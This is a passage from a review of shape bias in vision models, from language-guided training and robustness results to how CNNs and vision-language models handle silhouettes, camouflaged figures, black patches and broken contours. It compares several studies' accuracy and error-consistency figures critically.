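Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, changed what the network learns about the labels. To an ordinary training program, "wolf" is no closer to "dog" than to "lorry". Gowda and colleagues had a language model turn a description of each category into a list of numbers, then added a second term to the error:

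error = classification error + λ · (1/N²) ‖Sᵥ − Sₗ‖²

Sᵥ is a table of how similar the network's activity is for each pair of N pictures, and Sₗ is a table of how similar the descriptions of their categories are. The network thus learns to respond similarly to a wolf and a dog if their descriptions are similar. An alternative design passes the picture's features through a frozen part of the language model before they reach the classifier.

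Both designs gave more shape answers on cue-conflict images than ordinary training did, and lost less accuracy on repainted photographs. Gowda and colleagues did not test silhouettes or outlines. Their closest test used ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions, where accuracy rose from 10.6% to 15.0% with descriptions and to 12.1% with the alternative design. Many of these pictures have colour, shading and inner detail, so the network could have improved on them without getting better at recognising bare contours.

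### Whether more shape bias makes networks more robust

Much of the interest in shape bias comes from the hope that it makes networks robust, meaning that they still work when noise, blur, snow or fog spoils a picture. Geirhos and colleagues argued that it does, because noise easily destroys a texture but leaves the object's shape fairly intact. Their ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs coped better than the ordinary one with noise, low contrast and every other distortion they tried except blur.

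Results on a standard test with 15 kinds of image damage suggest that shape bias is not what protects a network. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average corruption error of 76.7, where lower is better. Training only on repainted photographs, which had raised shape bias to 81%, gave an error of 77.3. This network did better on noise but much worse on changes of brightness and on compressed images. Training on ordinary and repainted photographs together reduced the error to 69.3.

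Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, suspected that the variety of styles improved robustness and that shape bias was a by-product. They raised shape bias in other ways, for example by training networks on edge maps. They used 18-layer ResNets and 20 of ImageNet's labels to keep the experiments manageable. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs, and each named about 87% of undamaged photographs correctly. The table counts their answers to 100 cue-conflict images, and shape bias is calculated from those counts.

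| Extra training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

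Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75%, but accuracy on damaged photographs fell slightly. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias. All four networks trained on repainted pictures were more robust than the two that were not, which is consistent with variety of style improving robustness.

Mummadi and colleagues describe the network trained on edge maps as more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs, because it gave 46 shape answers compared with 34. The usual formula reverses that order, since the edge-map network also gave many more texture answers. Their argument still holds, because training on edge maps increased shape bias by either measure without improving robustness. However, the counts are small and come from only five categories.

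Another of their experiments suggests that a network that seems fragile may still contain robust features. They froze the filters of the network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scale and offset of its feature maps. Retraining on blurred photographs raised its accuracy on them from 43% to 77%. Retraining on repainted photographs raised the number of shape answers to a larger set of 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130. Ordinary training had apparently produced features that could cope with blur or respond to shape, but had given them little weight.

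Newer results are mixed. Under severe noise, blur or bad weather, the infant-vision networks of Lu and colleagues were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones, and the contrast filter contributed most to both this gain and their shape bias. Both designs by Gowda and colleagues relied more on shape, but only the one with descriptions beat ordinary training at every strength of adversarial attack, which is a small change designed to mislead a network. The other design did worse than ordinary training under weak attacks but best of all under strong ones.

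The infant-vision result seems to support Geirhos and colleagues, but the infant-vision networks had also trained on photographs with much of the blur and lost contrast used in robustness tests, which could itself make them more robust. Lu and colleagues' control networks could help separate the two explanations. They trained on the same kinds of altered photographs, but with the stages of development in random order, and had a lower shape bias. If the networks trained in the natural order are also more robust to noise and snow than these controls, variety in the training pictures can't be the whole reason.

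## How newer models do on silhouettes and outlines

The networks in the last section were trained on at most one or two million photographs, and researchers mainly changed how those photographs looked. Companies have since trained models on hundreds of times as many pictures, often with captions. In one test with black silhouettes, most of these newer models score higher than people who see each picture for a fifth of a second. In another, a group of open models gets more than nine in ten silhouettes wrong. Both results can be right because the tests differ in many ways.

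### What larger training sets changed

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of unusual pictures. They reused the silhouettes and edge maps from 2018, 160 of each, along with the answers ten people had given. The other sets included sketches, repainted photographs, and photographs with noise, blur or false colours. Of the 52 models, 24 were standard CNNs trained on ImageNet. Others were trained on between 14 million and 940 million pictures. One of these was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions.

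Averaged over the 17 sets, ResNet-50 named 55.9% of the pictures correctly, CLIP 70.8%, and Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million pictures, 82.9%. Several models outscored people on average, and larger training sets helped more than newer designs did. Models did better than people on 12 of the sets, but people did better on silhouettes, edge maps, sketches, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. Larger training sets also raised accuracy on these five sets, without closing the gap.

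The models' errors also remained unlike people's. Geirhos and colleagues again measured this with κ, the agreement between two observers' errors beyond chance. Averaged over all the sets, κ with people was 0.28 for CLIP, 0.21 for ResNet-50, and 0.17 for Noisy Student, the most accurate model. On the five sets where people still outperformed the models, however, the more accurate models made more human-like errors.

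By the same measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on repainted photographs failed on much the same silhouettes (κ = 0.67) but on quite different edge maps (κ = 0.10). For an ordinary ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, κ was about 0.7 on both silhouettes and edge maps. Training on repainted photographs therefore seems to change how a network handles lines much more than how it handles silhouettes, which fits the large improvement on drawings that Singer and colleagues found. However, a change in accuracy on edge maps would also have lowered κ.

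### Forty-five models on 80 silhouettes

In 2026, Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including the ResNet-50 that did as well as people on silhouettes with the help of prototypes. Fifteen were encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the researchers gave each one prototypes made from 80 other silhouettes. The other 30 were vision-language models (VLMs), which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. Seven of the VLMs had public weights, and the other 23 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The newest of those 23 were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though stronger models have come out since.

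The researchers gave the VLMs no example silhouettes. They asked what the black silhouette showed and listed the 16 categories. The table shows selected results.

| | Type | Correct | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 71.9% | 0.49 (average for two people) |
| BEiT | Encoder | 36.2% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | Encoder | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | Encoder | 76.2% | 0.22 |
| SigLIP | Encoder | 83.8% | 0.37 |
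| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Open VLM | 70.0% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed VLM | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed VLM | 82.3% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed VLM | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Closed VLM | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed VLM | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed VLM | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed VLM | 77.5% | 0.59 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models scored higher than people, including 25 of the 30 VLMs, but many of the leads are small. With 80 pictures, the 95% interval for a model's accuracy extends about 8 to 11 points either way, and only about a dozen of the 34 have intervals entirely above the human score of 71.9%. GPT-5.4-Pro has the highest score partly because the researchers left out unusable answers. It gave no usable answer for six silhouettes, and if those counted as wrong, its score would drop to 79%.

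People also saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, while the models had no time limit. The students who saw Baker and colleagues' ordinary silhouettes for a second or longer named about 95% of them. Those were different pictures, but the result suggests that 71.9% is far below what people can do with more time. The silhouettes used to test the newer models had also been online for years, so some of those models may have been trained on them.

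Even with these reservations, the VLM results are a large improvement on 2018. Like the VLMs, the four CNNs in the original study had no preparation for silhouettes, and they scored between 44% and 54% on the full set of 160. Most of the VLMs scored more than 70% on half of that set.

### Whether models miss the same silhouettes as people

A small example shows how κ differs from accuracy. Suppose that everyone recognizes 60 of 80 silhouettes and nobody recognizes the other 20. Four invented models then take the test:

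| Invented model | Easy silhouettes named | Hard silhouettes named | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 75% | 1.00 |
| B | 40 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 75% | −0.33 |
| C | 60 of 60 | 12 of 20 | 90% | 0.50 |
| D | 60 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0.00 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but A tends to misclassify the pictures that people get wrong, while B tends to classify those correctly. Model C misclassifies only pictures that people also get wrong, but its κ is half of A's because it makes fewer errors. Model D makes no errors, so there are none to compare with people's.

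People disagree about which silhouettes are hard, so Athreya and Malladi compared each model with the share of the ten people who recognized each picture. Only four of the 34 models that were more accurate than people also reached the average agreement between two people (κ = 0.489): Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 gave people's most common answer for 81% of the silhouettes and the correct answer for 78%, so it must have made some of the same mistakes as people.

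Athreya and Malladi conclude that being accurate doesn't make a model human-like. C and D show why this conclusion needs caution. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that κ cannot be high when two observers differ widely in accuracy. If a person is right on 72% of the pictures and a model on 84%, κ can be at most about 0.66, even if the model never fails where the person succeeds. SigLIP and Gemini 2.5 Pro look less human partly because they made fewer mistakes.

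This is only part of the reason. ViT-B/16 and GPT-5.5 both named 76.2% of the silhouettes, but their κ values were 0.22 and 0.51, respectively. Klein and colleagues suggest reading κ, for two equally accurate observers, as the share of pictures on which one might as well have copied the other's success or failure.

The number four is much less certain than the overall pattern. Klein and colleagues, two of whom helped propose the measure, found that a 95% interval for κ is still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, and they recommend at least 1,000. The width varies roughly inversely with the square root of the number of pictures, so it would be about 0.45 with 80. Averaging over ten people narrows the interval somewhat, but the difference between Gemini 3 Flash (κ = 0.482) and GPT-5.4-Pro (κ = 0.493) is still not meaningful. Between pairs of people, κ ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

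Klein and colleagues also recalculated the 2021 results. Every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking, though people still agreed with each other more than the models agreed with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a later test of models trained on pictures from the web, found a similar pattern, with κ between models and people ranging from 0.15 to 0.45.

### Naming silhouettes without a list

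In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. They tested 26 VLMs, 19 of them open models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The other seven were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast. To make the silhouettes, they took photographs with the object's pixels already marked, turned those pixels white and everything else black, cropped the picture tightly and limited its longer side to 200 pixels. The model had to name the object, and only an exact match counted.

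The table shows the average score of 16 open models on each of the six collections. The last column is the score on silhouettes divided by the score on the original pictures.

| Collection | Names | Original pictures | Silhouettes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, objects and animals | 100 | 41.4% | 6.2% | 15% |
| DIS5K, objects with intricate edges | 125 | 39.8% | 26.3% | 66% |
| ThinObject5K, thin objects | 193 | 47.5% | 46.5% | 98% |
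| PASCAL VOC, everyday categories | 20 | 64.2% | 44.9% | 70% |
| CUB-200, bird species | 200 | 10.5% | 0.7% | 7% |
| WTP-Bench, Pokémon characters | 1,160 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 25% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on the ImageNet-S photographs, fell from 84.55% to 17.12%. But it named 83.5% of the silhouettes in Athreya and Malladi's test, so most of the difference between the two results must come from the tests.

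One difference is whether the model gets a list of possible answers. A model that detects four legs and a long neck can rule out most names on a list of 16, and even a random guess from that list is right 6% of the time. Without a list, the model has to produce the name itself, and a random guess is almost never right.

The scoring makes this harder, because Baranwal and colleagues accepted no synonyms or broader terms. ImageNet-S has separate names for the Walker hound and the beagle, and the models confused their silhouettes more than 300 times. No model named the silhouette of a green mamba. A person would probably say "snake", which would also count as wrong. Exact names often depend on colour and markings rather than shape, and the green visible in the photograph of the snake is missing from its silhouette.

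The white figures may also have made the test harder. VGG-19 recognized far fewer silhouettes in white on black than in black on white, but nobody has checked how much this matters for VLMs. The small size could blur fine details such as a bird's beak, though it probably matters less for a bus or a bottle, since 200 pixels is not much less than the 224 that standard classifiers receive. Baranwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test size and contrast separately.

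The results suggest that the choice of categories matters more than the white figures, the size limit or the strict scoring, which were the same in all six collections. The open models kept 70% of their accuracy with 20 everyday categories but only 7% with 200 bird species. People also find it hard to tell a crow from a meadowlark by silhouette.

Human scores would help in interpreting the models' results, but Baranwal and colleagues report none for most of the collections. They say that dedicated fans recognize about 70% of first-generation Pokémon but close to none of the later ones, so a low score on all 1,160 doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at recognizing shapes.

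### A "universal" collapse with exceptions

Baranwal and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as universal and call it the "Texture Bias Cliff", but several of their results don't fit this description. For example, the open models lost only 0.9 points on thin objects. The researchers' explanation is that a wire or a comb has little surface to lose, which is reasonable but means that the loss depends on the object.

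Among the closed models, the results for Pokémon varied enormously:

| | Colour pictures | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.59% | 27.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.09% | 53.10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.97% | 49.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.24% | 30.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.19% | 23.02% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.31% | 8.53% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 46.90% | 7.93% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 named only two fewer characters out of 1,160 when the colour was removed. This is so unusual that something may have gone wrong with its colour test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept four-fifths of its accuracy and named 53% of the silhouettes from more than a thousand possibilities, so it must have got a good deal of information from the contours.

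The figures for individual models are also inconsistent. In a separate table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 33.6% on first-generation silhouettes and 18.4% on eighth-generation ones. It would have to average 64% on the six generations in between to reach its overall score of 53.1%, but Baranwal and colleagues report that accuracy declines from the oldest characters to the newest.

They also argue that the failure is "architectural" (caused by the models' design) because open models with 26 billion parameters did no better on Pokémon silhouettes than much smaller ones. But nearly all of these models scored close to zero, where a real improvement is hard to see. Larger models weren't clearly better at naming the colour pictures either, and the best open model on both kinds of picture had only 4 billion parameters. The models also differ in age and training data, which could hide an effect of size.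 Even if adding parameters doesn't help, that wouldn't rule out an improvement from better training data.

When the open models were wrong about a Pokémon silhouette, 79% of their answers were characters from the first generation, which makes up only 20% of the set. On ImageNet-S, they answered "Afghan hound" more than 17,800 times. In 2018, VGG-19 similarly labelled outlines "envelope" or "corkscrew" again and again. A VLM may also repeat a few familiar answers when the picture contains little information.

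### Figures hidden among dots

A silhouette marks which pixels belong to the object. In *ChromouVQA*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) removed this cue by redrawing black-and-white figures of animals, words and three-digit numbers as patterns of small coloured shapes, like the dot pictures in tests for colour blindness. The figure and the background differ only in their mix of colours. They tested 15 VLMs, and the newest closed model was Claude Sonnet 4.

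| | Clean silhouettes | Camouflaged figures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 72.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after extra training | 71.9% | 47.7% |

The 11 open models ranged from 12% to 60% on the clean silhouettes. These scores probably include words and numbers as well as objects, but the gap between the columns is much too large for that to matter. Claude Sonnet 4 could name most of the shapes when they were black on white, but almost none when it had to separate them from the background first. Baker and colleagues suspected a similar weakness in VGG-19, which had trouble with glass figurines and outlines.

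Training can reduce this weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on 10,800 pairs of clean and camouflaged figures. The training moved each model's internal description of a camouflaged figure towards that of its clean version and away from those of other figures. The Qwen model's score on camouflaged figures rose from 0.1% to 47.7%. It reached only 21.6% when trained on the camouflaged figures without this step. People still scored almost twice as high as the best of these models.

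### Animals made of black patches

In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 11 VLMs on animal photographs that a program had reduced to sparse patches of black and white. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5V-Turbo. The researchers told each model that the picture was a high-contrast rendering, advised it to group the patches into one shape, and asked which animal it showed. An answer counted as correct if the animal's name or a synonym appeared anywhere in the reply.

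The models scored between 54% and 88% when given no list of options. This supports the idea that the very low scores in *BareBones* come largely from its specific names and strict scoring. People scored 71%, but that figure comes from about 35 answers, as seven participants each saw about five of these pictures.

Six of the models did better on the patches than on a larger set of ordinary animal photographs. Pu and colleagues suggest that removing the texture may make the shape easier to pick out. A simpler explanation is that they kept only 306 of the 800 converted pictures, discarding those that people couldn't recognize or that had come out badly. The patches also preserve some surface pattern. More than a third of the source photographs show pandas, tigers, giraffes, leopards, zebras or skunks, whose markings are large enough to survive in black and white.

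The same kinds of animal were much harder to recognize when a program drew them with letters and symbols, so that only the density of the characters showed the shape. GLM-5V-Turbo, the best model on the patches with 88%, recognized none of these. GPT-4o did best with 47%, and GPT-5.5 scored less than 1%. People scored 69%. Apparently, a model that can recognize a shape made of black patches can't always recognize one made of something else.

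Newer versions were not always better on the patches either. GPT-5.5 scored 73%, while GPT-5.1 scored 85%. GPT-5.5 also scored lower than GPT-5.1 on Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes (76% versus 81%), though that difference is within the margin of error.

### Complete and broken contours

There is less evidence about line pictures. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. They used software to extract the contours from colour photographs of objects in 12 categories, without backgrounds. They then replaced the contours with rows of separate dots or short lines and removed more and more of the pieces. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds.

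On the complete contours, people made almost no errors, and most of the models did about as well. In 2020, by contrast, CNNs scored 14–38% on edge maps. One reason for the difference may be that the researchers used 120 pictures to train a new final layer for many of the models, though they also tested models with their original labels. The results are therefore better evidence that the models could tell line pictures apart than that they would label them correctly without this training.

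Most models failed once the contours were in pieces. The table uses the curves Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results. Random guessing would be right 8% of the time.

| Pieces remaining | People | Models with original labels | Models with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With few pieces, the retrained models did about as well as people. But people gained much more from each added piece, presumably because they joined the pieces into a shape. People also did better with short lines that followed the contour than with dots, which don't show its direction. The models did better with lines too, but by a smaller margin, and those with the largest margin tended to be the most accurate.

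GPT-4o came close to people's accuracy without any retraining. Across the 1,038 retrained models, the size of the original training set accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy, and model design mattered little. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that models can learn to join contours if they have enough training data. But very large collections contain more drawings, diagrams and logos, so models trained on them may do better simply because they were trained on more line images.

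These results don't show how newer models handle an outline with nothing inside it, because the extracted contours probably include inner edges, such as the rim of a pan. No study seems to have used a recent VLM to repeat Baker and colleagues' comparison of black figures and their traced outlines. Doing so would require only the 80 silhouettes that Athreya and Malladi used, a program to trace their edges, and the same list of 16 names.
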